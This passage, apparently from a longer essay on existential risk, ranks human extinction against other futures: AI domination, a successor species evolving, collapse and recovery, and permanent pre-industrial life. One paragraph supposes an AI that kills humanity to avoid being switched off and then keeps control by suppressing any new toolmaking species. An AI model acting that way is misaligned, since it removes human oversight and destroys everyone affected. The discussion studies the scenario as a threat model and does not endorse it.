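Cohen thought his conservatism was incompatible with the view that we should always bring about the best outcome. But we can still use it to rank outcomes. As Mogensen points out, we can give weight in the ranking to how long valuable things last.

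Mogensen argues, however, that conservatism supports survival less than its defenders claim. One obstacle is greedy neutrality, which can cancel the value of preserving humanity. He also considers futures in which suffering outweighs happiness. Any minimally plausible view, he says, must allow that extinction would be better if enough future lives were horrible, and he doubts that the value of keeping humanity could tip the balance towards survival even in milder cases. Cohen meant his bias to protect only things that are valuable on the whole, which is why he excluded unjust social arrangements that have some good features. Mogensen takes a future with more suffering than happiness as strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole.

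That inference seems too quick for some tyrannies. When a small group torments everyone else, the misery is strong evidence against the regime, but the victims are still just as worth preserving. A conservative could then want the people to survive and the regime to fall. The inference is more convincing when the suffering comes from what most people willingly do, for example if a whole society lived off the labour of tormented digital minds.

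Others doubt that humanity is worth conserving even as it is. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would be no special tragedy if humankind ended, because the species "has lost its worthy status". Anyone who wants to conserve valuable things must also consider the other species that humans are destroying. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, amphibians and reptiles have been dying out at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions, and the losses could match those events within as little as three centuries. New species may eventually replace them, but a conservative wants to keep the ones that exist.

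### Living under someone else's power

Other accounts give a central place to freedom or self-government. The republican tradition, whose best-known living defender is Philip Pettit, understands freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) compares people under a benevolent superintelligent AI to pets with kind owners, who can run and play only as long as the owners allow it.

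This changes the ranking considerably. Comfortable powerlessness had the second-highest average welfare in the invented set, at 7, and harsh totalitarianism had 1, but for a republican, people in both futures live at someone else's mercy. Sparrow says the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' capacity to overthrow it. A locked-in ruler has by definition removed that check, however gently it governs. Pre-industrial people might do better than people in either future. They would probably have landlords and chiefs, but nobody would rule the whole world, and a village could throw out its chief. The mediocre future also drops in the ranking if its wealth depends on conscious digital beings that society treats as software.

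None of this determines where extinction ranks, and the two obvious ways of placing it both go wrong. If we rank futures by how little domination they contain, an empty world ranks above a flourishing world in which one employer bullies one clerk. Pure negative utilitarianism has the same problem, because it ranks an empty world above a paradise that contains one brief, mild pain. If we instead rank futures by how much freedom they contain, extinction can never rank above a tyranny, however horribly the tyrant treats people, because an empty world contains no freedom.

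Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions how bad domination is. A perfectly good God could interfere in our lives whenever he chose, and we could not overrule or remove him. Sparrow's argument would then give us reason to hope that no such God exists. A republican could accept that conclusion, as some atheists do. But many people would welcome a benevolent God, so they evidently don't think that living under a power they can't resist is always worse than not living.

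### Resisting and preferring extinction

A woman who risks her life fighting a dictator needn't think that his subjects would be better off dead. She may hope to win, or she may think it shameful to obey. Her reasons are about what to do, and most of them depend on someone surviving to be free. Sparrow's conclusion is also about what to do. He says we have strong reason to halt research that might produce superintelligent AI. Halting it would spare people domination by the AI and leave them alive.

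Conservatism gives even less reason to prefer extinction. If what survives is no longer worth keeping, conservatives lose a reason to want it to continue, but its end could be an improvement only for some other reason, such as the suffering involved.

For people who value humanity as a shared project, extinction may not be the worst outcome, because a project can turn into something worse than its own end. The founders of a charity that fed the poor would want it to close if its new managers began poisoning its clients. Likewise, people who hope for a more just and peaceful world could prefer that the human project end rather than become a permanent system of cruelty. It is unclear whether brutal totalitarianism would be worse than extinction on this view, since its subjects would still have families and might keep some traditions alive in secret.

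Averaged perfectionism gives the most direct reason to prefer extinction, even when everyone alive is content. It implies that pre-industrial farmers would make history worse merely by achieving less than their ancestors did. That seems a better reason to doubt the averaging than to prefer that the farmers not exist.

In the table below, "above" means better than extinction and "below" means worse. The two perfectionist columns treat excellence as the only good and use the invented scores. The other accounts allow for other values, so they rank astronomical suffering by Mogensen's minimum requirement that enough horrible lives make extinction better.

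| Outcome | Excellence, added up | Excellence, averaged | Shared project | Conservatism | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | Above | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| Recovered collapse | Above | Above | Above | Above | Above |
| Permanent pre-industrial survival | Above | Below | Above | Above | Above |
| Harsh totalitarianism | Above | Above | Unsettled | Above | Unsettled |
| Brutal totalitarianism | Above | Below | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
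| Comfortable powerlessness | Above | Below | Unsettled | Above | Unsettled |
| Mediocre future | Above | Above | Above | Above | Unsettled |
| Astronomical suffering | Above | Below | Below | Below | Below |

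## Would another intelligent species evolving later make extinction less bad?

If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve and build its own civilization, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Anyone who values good lives regardless of species should therefore place some value on a world without us. Most of these comparisons instead assume that nobody replaces us.

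If extinction means that no successors carry on what mattered about us, the later arrival of another intelligent species might mean that humanity's death was not extinction. Nobody could know this for a very long time, so it is simpler to call the event extinction and consider the chance of a successor when judging how bad it is.

### Putting a value on the chance

Suppose that q is the chance that a successor species arises and builds a civilization, v is the value of its future as a fraction of the value of ours, and V is the value of our own good future. Extinction is then worth

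q × v × V

instead of zero. If V is 8,000, as for flourishing, q is 0.1 and v is 0.5, extinction is worth 400. That puts it above permanent pre-industrial survival (10), comfortable powerlessness (70) and harsh totalitarianism (100), but below the mediocre future (500).

Even a small chance of a successor species can change the ranking. With v at 0.5, extinction becomes less bad than pre-industrial survival once q passes 0.25%, harsh totalitarianism once q passes 2.5%, and the mediocre future once q passes 12.5%. But with q at 10%, extinction still loses 7,600 of the good future's 8,000 units of flourishing, so the possibility of a successor hardly weakens the case for preventing extinction when that future is the alternative.

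Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, makes a similar comparison using only three probabilities: that humans permanently avoid extinction, that intelligent life would re-evolve without us, and that the new species would then avoid its own extinction. Human extinction is preferable only if the product of the second and third exceeds the first. If intelligence had a 10% chance of re-evolving, the new species would have to be more than ten times as likely as we are to last. Tonn concludes that humans are "earth-life's best bet".

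The example with 400 undervalues survival, because a successor could also evolve if humanity died out later. Suppose pre-industrial people died out with plenty of habitable time left, and the chance of a successor was still 0.1. Their survival would then be worth 10 + 400 = 410, slightly more than immediate extinction. Extinction would rank higher only if survival lowered the chance of a successor by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Survival could easily do that, since people hunt large animals and occupy land that a rival species would need. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology would be even better able to suppress rivals, and might last until no time was left for a successor to evolve.

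### How much time is left

The Sun is getting brighter, which will eventually make Earth too hot for complex life and disrupt the carbon cycle that plants depend on. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimate that complex life has another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) estimate that the whole biosphere will end in 0.5 to 1.5 billion years.

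A technological species might have less time than that. Mills and colleagues cite estimates that people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and that open fires need about 88%. They expect oxygen to decline before the biosphere ends, so humans or animals like us would die out before simpler organisms. Still, a billion years is about fifteen times as long as the time since an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, when our ancestors were small mammals.

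### Is intelligence a hard step?

The main argument that intelligence is rare comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983, he noticed that humans had appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, a similar length of time to the Sun's total lifespan of about 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are very different processes, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer. Most planets then never produce intelligent life, and on the few that do, it has to appear before the star makes the planet uninhabitable, most likely near the end of that period.

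In Carter's model, the delay comes from a few "hard steps", unlikely evolutionary changes that must happen in order and would each take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. On a planet that completes all n steps, the last one comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. By current estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable, humans appeared about 80% of the way through, which fits four steps. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson 2025) adds the long delays that followed some steps, such as the time photosynthesis took to fill the air with oxygen. The best fit is then two or three steps, including the emergence of humans.

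Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how long such steps take, using the dates of the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They corrected for the fact that we could only observe a planet where every step had succeeded. In one version with all four steps, they put a 99.97% probability on rates that give a planet like Earth less than a 1% chance of producing intelligent life in time.

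That is the chance for a lifeless planet, but Earth would still have complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals unless the disaster that killed us also destroyed most complex life. The value of q then depends on how hard it is to get from animals to a species that can build a civilization. Mills and colleagues compare eight published lists of candidate hard steps, and all eight include the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Watson counts that step as unlikely because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

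If this last step has a constant chance of happening each year, q is

1 − e^(−T/W)

where T is the time left and W is the average wait for the step. The table takes T as a billion years and v as 0.5, and shows which of the invented outcomes that are worth more than zero would rank below extinction.

| Average wait (W) | Chance of a successor (q) | Value of extinction | Positive outcomes that rank below extinction |
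|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | Over 99.9% | About 4,000 | Mediocre future, harsh totalitarianism, comfortable powerlessness, pre-industrial survival |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 2,528 | The same four |
| 5 billion years | 18% | 725 | The same four |
| 10 billion years | 9.5% | 381 | Harsh totalitarianism, comfortable powerlessness, pre-industrial survival |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 40 | Pre-industrial survival |
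| 1,000 billion years | 0.1% | 4 | None |

A hard step takes longer on average than Earth's habitable lifetime of 5 to 6 billion years. So if the last step is hard, q is below about 0.18, but it could still be large enough to change the ranking. The example's figure of 0.1 corresponds to an average wait of about 9.5 billion years.

The fossil record gives some evidence that another technological species would not evolve very quickly. Oxygen has been high enough for humans for about 400 million years. If technological species arose every 50 million years on average, the chance that none would have appeared before us in that time is only about 1 in 3,000. Mills and colleagues say that evidence of a civilization from the distant past would arguably be missing or hard to recognise, but this is a weak reason to think there was one.

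The record can't show how long intelligence takes to evolve on average, because however rare that step is, nobody would be around to ask unless it had happened here. The calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that is most relevant to successors assumes that two steps could begin only after oxygen had risen, with intelligence possible only once vertebrates lived on land. It still gives over 60% probability to rates that make intelligent life less likely than one in a trillion. But that figure depends heavily on their starting assumptions, which allowed for average waits of up to 10^10 billion years, and they acknowledge that the data fit a long wait and an extremely long one equally well.

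Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also mention a rule of reasoning, the self-indication assumption, that would reverse their result. Under this rule, our existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers, and so for theories on which intelligence evolves easily. They set the rule aside because it also strongly supports bizarre theories, as long as they imply enough observers.

### The case against hard steps

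When an evolutionary change has happened only once, biologists often infer that it was unlikely. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which suggests that they are not hard to evolve, whereas human-like intelligence seems to have evolved once. Mills and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this inference. Other lineages may have made the same change and then died out without a trace. The first species to make it may also have taken over the niche and kept others out. Humans may similarly have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers still debate this.

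They also question how unusual human abilities are. Crows use tools, and wolves follow another animal's gaze. Octopuses solve problems too, although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. In their alternative account, humans appeared late because Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them, and none of the evolutionary steps leading to humans need have been improbable.

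Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* concludes that other intelligent life could readily emerge if we went extinct. That would follow most easily if our presence stops other species from evolving human-like intelligence. But our presence can explain the absence of another technological species only for the last few hundred thousand years, not for the hundreds of millions of years before us when there was already enough oxygen. Other environmental limits may explain some of that delay, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. If humans did drive out their closest rivals, the species best placed to succeed us are already gone.

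Some animals have evolved the same traits repeatedly, but this doesn't settle whether another technological species would evolve after us. Big Think describes sea turtles that evolved adaptations for eating seagrass several times, as the habitat came and went. Those turtles started from similar bodies and needed modest changes to their jaws and limbs. Chimpanzees are a much better starting point for a technological species than most animals, but we don't know how many further changes they would need or how unlikely those changes are.

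Astronomers may eventually find evidence about some of the steps. If many Earth-like planets turned out to have oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life, that would be evidence against oxygen-producing photosynthesis being a hard step. We would learn little about q from this, since that step has already happened on Earth. Signs of technology on other planets would be much more relevant to q.

### What a successor's future would be worth

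Bostrom doubts that a successor is likely and thinks that one might not be worth much. He argues that intelligence may be necessary for the kind of future we hope for but isn't sufficient, and that nothing guarantees another species would have enough of the qualities we have reason to value.

How far this lowers v depends on what makes a future valuable. If it is the welfare of whoever lives in it, we have no obvious reason to expect another species to do worse than we would, and it might treat other animals better. If value depends on particular human concerns, such as our kind of friendship or love of music, a species with a different social life could build a lasting civilization that contains little of value.

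V is the value of a good human future, not the expected value of our future, so v should be less than 1 even for a successor expected to do as well as humanity. In the earlier example based on Parfit's doubts, survival had an expected value of only 825, so a successor with the same prospects would have a v of about 0.1. If q is also 0.1, extinction would be worth about 83, more than comfortable powerlessness but less than harsh totalitarianism. If the successor were more likely than we are to create astronomical suffering, v could be negative, and the chance of a successor would then make extinction worse.

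A late start also matters if the successor species never leaves Earth. If Earth has a billion habitable years left, a species that appeared 300 million years from now could last at most 70% as long as we could. The delay may matter much less if civilizations can settle other star systems.

On some accounts of value, another intelligent species would not make human extinction less bad. A species descended from chimpanzees might dig up our cities, but it would not continue the shared project that Adams valued or be the humanity that Frick wanted to preserve.

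For a pure negative utilitarian, a possible successor makes extinction less appealing. Suppose the successor's future would contain 500 units of suffering, half as much as the flourishing outcome. If the chance of a successor, q, is 0.1, extinction would bring 50 units of expected suffering. That is worse than comfortable powerlessness (10 units) or pre-industrial survival (40 units), if no successor would follow those outcomes.

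### What the disaster leaves behind

The chance that another intelligent species evolves after us depends heavily on what kills us. Bostrom points out that it is lower if the great apes and our other close relatives die too, as he expects in many extinction scenarios. The chance would probably be highest after a pandemic that killed only humans. Live Science's *When humans are gone, what animals might evolve to have our smarts* suggests chimpanzees and bonobos as possible replacements, since they already have opposable thumbs and make tools in the wild. But a disease that could kill every human might also infect them, because they are so closely related to us.

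An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would be worse for potential successors. It wiped out nearly all land animals heavier than about 25 kg, and most adult chimpanzees weigh more than that. A successor would probably have to evolve from smaller animals, as we did. Our evolution from them took about 66 million years, which is a small part of the time Earth has left as a habitable planet, but it may have needed luck that would not be repeated.

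If only microbes survived, a successor would be very unlikely. The oldest clear fossils of complex cells are about 1.65 billion years old, so evolution took longer to get from those cells to humans than Earth is likely to stay habitable. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo an evolutionary step, and a disaster that left only microbes would undo several.

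If AI causes human extinction, another intelligent species may never evolve, even if every other species survives at first. An AI system that killed humanity because we competed with it for resources or might switch it off, and then stayed in control of the planet, would have the same reasons to stop any other species that began to develop technology. Stopping a few bands of toolmaking apes would be far easier than defeating an industrial civilization. The AI might even stop them without noticing them, if it had already covered their habitat with power plants and data centres. As long as it stayed in control, q would be close to zero. The AI might have value of its own, and *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) considers what kind of successor could hand down humanity's value, but that is a separate question from whether another species would evolve.

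An AI might also destroy humanity and then break down, or leave Earth for better sources of energy. The chance of a successor would then depend on the state of the planet, as it would after any other disaster. But if half of the risk of extinction came from AI that would stay in control, and q was 0 in those cases and 0.1 in all others, the average value of extinction in the example would fall from 400 to 200. Preventing extinction by such an AI and securing flourishing instead would gain 8,000 units, while doing the same for a pandemic that spared the apes would gain 7,600.

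## How much is lost if civilization collapses and then recovers?

If a catastrophe destroyed industrial civilization but left some people alive, their descendants could rebuild, so recovery wouldn't depend on another species evolving. On the invented numbers, a collapse followed by recovery is worth 7,920, only 80 less than flourishing. Those 80 units count the years of advanced civilization that humanity misses while it rebuilds, but not the deaths and hardship of the collapse. The 7,920 also assumes that recovery succeeds, that the rebuilt civilization is no more likely than ours to destroy itself, and that its values are as good as ours would have been.

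### Deaths, delay and who counts

On the total view, the deaths in a collapse hardly affect the sum. Suppose the 1,000 units of life in the flourishing future stand for the 10^16 lives that Bostrom thinks the Earth has room for. One unit is then ten trillion lives. A collapse that killed 99% of the eight billion people alive today would be the worst event in history, but those deaths would lower the total by less than a thousandth of a unit.

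Delay matters little for a similar reason. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief". He expects a technologically mature civilization to start with one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of the solar system. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. Nearly all the value therefore comes late, and whether humanity gets onto a good path matters much more than when. Delay loses a larger share of the value if people never leave Earth, but the share is still small. If the flourishing future lasts a billion years, the table's 1% loss corresponds to a delay of ten million years. A delay of 5,000 years would lose 0.04 of the 8,000 units.

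This reasoning depends on a long future. The paper *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model in which every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The future is then worth

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, the expected value of the future after the next century is 999 centuries' worth, but if the risk is 20%, it is only four. A collapse that ruined the next century and changed nothing afterwards would lose a thousandth as much as extinction at the lower risk, and a fifth as much at the higher risk.

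People who give priority to those now alive weigh these losses in almost the opposite way. For them, the deaths and hardship are most of the loss, and a war that kills 99% of the population is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone. They care much less about whether the survivors' distant descendants rebuild and what values they have. A recovery that takes two hundred years is no better for people alive today than one that takes two million, since they won't live to see either.

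Bostrom's argument that timing matters little, even on a person-affecting view, is about people who already live in a technologically mature civilization. They might live indefinitely, so how much life they get would depend on the resources they control, not the date. People who die before that civilization arrives get none of this extra life, so a delay of a few decades could be very bad for them.

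For someone who values humanity as a shared project, how long recovery takes matters less than what the survivors preserve. Descendants who rebuilt within a century, using our libraries, would be continuing the project. It is less clear that they would be if they rebuilt after 5,000 years and knew us only from ruins.

### The chance that recovery fails

Suppose that recovery has a probability of 0.9 and that humanity otherwise goes extinct. The expected value after a collapse is

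0.9 × 7,920 = 7,128

which is a loss of 872 from the original 8,000. Of that loss, 800 comes from the 10% chance that recovery fails, and the other 72 comes from delay in the cases where it succeeds. If failure meant that people survived without ever rebuilding, the loss would be 871.

Now suppose that recovery leads to the mediocre future, worth 500, half the time. The expected value falls to

0.9 × (0.5 × 7,920 + 0.5 × 500) = 3,789

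and the loss rises to 4,211. The table splits up the losses for these cases and two others.

| After the collapse | Expected value | Loss | From failed recovery | From delay | From a mediocre recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recovery | 7,920 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 97% chance of recovery | 7,682 | 318 | 240 | 78 | 0 |
| 90% chance of recovery | 7,128 | 872 | 800 | 72 | 0 |
| 90% chance, mediocre half the time | 3,789 | 4,211 | 800 | 36 | 3,375 |

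The last row exaggerates the harm of the collapse if we might have ended up in the mediocre future anyway, because the collapse is to blame only for making that future more likely. If the mediocre future was already as likely as flourishing, the expected value before the collapse was 4,250, and the collapse loses only 461 of it, or about 11%.

### Would enough people survive?

Few people have studied this question. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says that no university has a department for it, and suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water and government, failing at once for more than six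 months. She considers three cases.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe climate change, as in a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

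She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

Her argument relies on what she calls the grace period, when survivors could live on leftover food, fuel and tools. She estimates it would last between a year and a decade or more. Even in the mildest case, she expects violent competition for supplies to cut four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. Those left would have time to learn to farm, fish or hunt, and many would already know how, since one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people. For example, about ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from a group of roughly 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

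Rodriguez also considers evidence against her view. The members of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied when ice stranded them in the Arctic, but they died, while the local Inuit, who knew how to hunt there, survived. She replies that survivors of a collapse would have access to written advice. When she searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that such expeditions had lacked, she found nearly all of it, or a close substitute.

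Her other main argument is that survivors would be scattered. If n groups each have a probability d of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is d^n. For 800 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, this is about 1 in 3,000. For 80 groups of 100,000 people with the same 99% chance each, it is 45%. Rodriguez admits that the method understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. If there were a 5% chance of a disease or a long winter that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

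These are one careful person's judgements more than measurements. Rodriguez spent one to ten hours on each of several subtopics, drew on interviews, popular books and some academic papers, and calls the work a first step.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez estimated the chance of recovery in a draft that she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted more than two years later, warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Humans took about 250,000 years to reach technological society the first time. She guesses that surviving objects and knowledge would make the second time between 3 and 90 times faster, which gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic one of 1,000 to 33,000. From how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural threats, she estimates the risk of natural extinction at about 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of surviving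 long enough to recover.

These odds are high largely because she assumes that people will rebuild unless nature kills them first, which leaves out the possibility that they survive but never industrialize. That possibility is hard to judge, because many societies invented farming independently but the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song China came close to industrializing. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. If the average wait for such conditions is 10,000 years, 90% of reruns of history would industrialize between about 500 and 30,000 years after farming began. If industrializing as early as Britain did was a one-in-ten stroke of luck, the average wait rises to about 90,000 years. At her rate of natural extinction, industry would then have about a 91% chance of returning before people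 die out, even without help from our books and ruins.

Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024) uses historical data to estimate how long it would take to get from foraging back to modern industry, if recovery happened. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This includes about 2,000 years to reach settled farming, 2,500 to develop complex pre-industrial states and 500 to industrialize. The 2,500 figure comes from the histories of 23 regions, and the 500 figure from the decline since 1300 in the share of people working on farms. The total assumes favourable conditions, and no real society went through all three stages at these typical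 speeds. According to the post, a return to pre-industrial complexity is likely if the collapse hasn't ruined the environment, but the final step to industry is "quite uncertain".

One reason for doubt is that we have already burned much of the easily reached coal. In a video script summarising a chapter of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), A Happier World argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, but that the 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize without accessible coal. It therefore recommends closing coal plants quickly, which would also help the climate. Rodriguez is less worried about a first recovery. The world's largest coal mine, in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Great Britain's output in 1850, and its coal lies near the surface. Charcoal could also replace some coal. She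 is much less confident that enough resources would remain to rebuild after many collapses.

Lost knowledge seems a smaller obstacle, though not a trivial one. Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete and did not recover the skill until 1824, even though the Pantheon and Colosseum were still standing. But Rodriguez points out that we have printed books in 2.6 million libraries. About 80,000 of these are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Still, people learn many skills in medicine and science from each other rather than from books.

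The recoveries that people usually cite also followed disasters much smaller than the collapse of civilization. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, but it had help from the rest of Japan. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population took two centuries to return to its earlier level. No known disaster has killed more than 20% of the people in the world.

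### Running the same risks twice

A rebuilt civilization would eventually rediscover nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. How much this adds to the loss depends on how much of the dangerous period has passed when civilization collapses. *High risk, low reward* discusses the hypothesis that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction stays high for a few centuries and then drops sharply. Suppose this period lasts five centuries, with a 10% risk of extinction in each, and civilization collapses after three. Without the collapse, humanity would have had an 81% chance (0.9^2) of surviving the last two centuries. A rebuilt civilization that faced all five again would have a 59% chance (0.9^5).

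With the invented numbers and a 0.9 probability of recovery, the collapse lowers the expected value from 6,480 to about 4,209. Roughly 1,565 of that loss comes from repeating the dangerous centuries, more than twice as much as from the chance that recovery fails. The loss from repeating them disappears if the collapse happens at the start of the period. It also disappears if the risk never falls, because the second attempt is then no more dangerous than continuing the first. *High risk, low reward* argues that we should take this possibility seriously.

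Civilization could also collapse again after every recovery. Bostrom doubts this could continue indefinitely. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilization but too weak to kill everyone, and would have to recur each time, even if later civilizations learned from earlier ones. The longer the cycle lasts, the more likely it is to end, either in technological maturity or in permanent ruin.

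### Would a restart improve our values?

Some people hope that survivors would learn from the disaster and build a wiser society, which might be more careful with dangerous technology if it knew how its predecessor had destroyed itself. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers both extinction and unrecovered collapse unlikely after a catastrophe, so he thinks values are the more important question. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he warns that a recovered world's political and ethical systems might be much worse than today's dominant ones.

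The early years give some reason to agree with him. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize the remaining supplies and kill their competitors or let them starve, so the founders of the new societies might well be the people most willing to do this. If recovery took a century, people would probably keep most of our values, faults included. If it took thousands of years, the survivors' descendants would live through a long era of farming states, and many such states in the past had hereditary rulers and slaves. Modern ideas of equality might emerge again, but nobody knows how likely that is.

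With the invented numbers, suppose that flourishing and the mediocre future are equally likely without a collapse, and that civilization has a 90% chance of recovering from one. On the total view, the collapse would leave expected value unchanged if it raised the chance of flourishing after recovery from 50% to about 57%. For someone who gives flourishing only a 2% chance today, a rise to 3% would be enough.

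The case for a restart therefore looks strongest to pessimists, but their reasons for pessimism usually undermine it. If they expect a mediocre future because people are selfish, or because competition rewards ruthlessness, a rebuilt civilization would have the same problem. They would need to believe that something specific to our history has gone wrong and that a second history would probably avoid it. Even then, the billions of deaths in the collapse have almost no weight in the break-even figures. Anyone who finds it monstrous to accept those deaths for a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of flourishing has a reason to doubt the total view, or at least to deny that it determines what we may do.

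## Is permanent pre-industrial survival better than extinction?

After a collapse, almost all the remaining value lies in the chance of recovery. If the survivors never rebuilt industry, their descendants would farm, herd or forage until the last of them died. This unrecovered collapse is worth +10 on the invented numbers, slightly better than extinction and far worse than flourishing. Whether to trust that figure depends on how many people would live this way, for how long, and how good their lives would be.

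### Ways of getting stuck

Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation includes unrecovered collapse, recurrent collapse, and plateauing, in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far short of what is possible. These outcomes would be very different to live through, since a plateau could preserve modern medicine for as long as it lasted, while no generation after an unrecovered collapse would have such medicine again.

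He doubts that any of them would last indefinitely. Anyone who predicts an unrecovered collapse has to explain why nobody ever rebuilds. Perhaps the catastrophe destroys some critical resource for good, or the human gene pool degenerates, or people discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization and can't erase the knowledge. A plateau might need a world regime that blocks new technology and stays in power through pervasive surveillance and mind-control drugs. His argument against endless cycles of collapse also applies to plateaus, which become less likely to continue the longer they last.

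A rough calculation supports his doubt that a collapse would be permanent. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that warm periods have come about every 100,000 years and lasted about 15,000. People seem to have had similar mental abilities during the last three, but farming arose only in the current one, so perhaps a third of warm periods are stable enough for farming. At that rate, a billion years would contain about 3,300 suitable periods. If each had a 0.1% chance of an industrial revolution, the chance of at least one would be 96%.

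This assumes that the chance in each period is independent of the others. If industry depends on coal that we have already burned, the chance could be close to zero in every period. Humanity might also die out before it had many tries. At the rate of natural extinction used in the previous section, about 1 in 870,000 per year, it would last through fewer than nine climate cycles on average, and perhaps three of them would suit farming. A group with barely enough members to avoid inbreeding would not last as long. Baum and colleagues think it could persist for many generations on a remote island, but probably not for thousands or millions of years. So a collapse without recovery would most likely end in extinction eventually.

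### How many people, for how long

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth amounts to about 10^18 years of life. If the flourishing future contains that much life, each of its 1,000 units is 10^15 years. The table below measures several pre-industrial worlds in the same units, again assuming a net welfare of 1 per unit. Ten million is towards the high end of estimates for the world's population before farming, and 500 million is roughly the population in 1600. The mixed world has 500 million people in the 5% of years that suit farming and ten million in the rest.

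| Pre-industrial world | How long it lasts | Units of life | Value | Share of flourishing's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million foragers | 870,000 years | 0.009 | +0.009 | 0.0001% |
| 500 million farmers | 870,000 years | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.005% |
| 10 million foragers | 1 billion years | 10 | +10 | 0.1% |
| Farmers in good climates, foragers otherwise | 1 billion years | 35 | +35 | 0.4% |
| 500 million farmers | 1 billion years | 500 | +500 | 6% |

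The original +10 therefore corresponds to ten million foragers who last as long as Earth stays habitable. That is too high if humanity dies out at the natural rate, and much too low if a world of farmers endures. Counting lives rather than years of life would be misleading here. If people lived for 30 years on average, 500 million farmers over a billion years would make up about 1.7 × 10^16 lives. That is more lives than in the flourishing future, but only half as many years of life.

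Every world in the table is better than extinction and still loses at least 94% of the value of flourishing. Greaves gives two reasons why humans matter so much among Earth's species, which help explain both results. Humans have a high capacity for well-being, and their intelligence has let them develop technologies that raise living standards, support huge populations and might one day take them beyond Earth. Permanently pre-industrial people would keep the capacity for well-being but lose most of what their intelligence could have achieved.

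The loss would be much smaller if these lives were better than the table assumes. With a net welfare of 8 per unit, the same as in the flourishing future, a population of 500 million farmers lasting a billion years would be worth 4,000, half as much as the flourishing future. Someone could consider that a great disappointment but not nearly as bad as extinction. The earlier estimate that a peaceful, low-technology billion years would lose 99% of the value was based on there being a hundredth as much life.

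Even the happiest farming world, however, would be worth very little compared with a civilization that spreads through space. Bostrom gives 10^34 years of biological human life as a lower bound for what the accessible universe could hold, which is 2 × 10^16 times as much as the farming world would have.

### What people in small societies say about their lives

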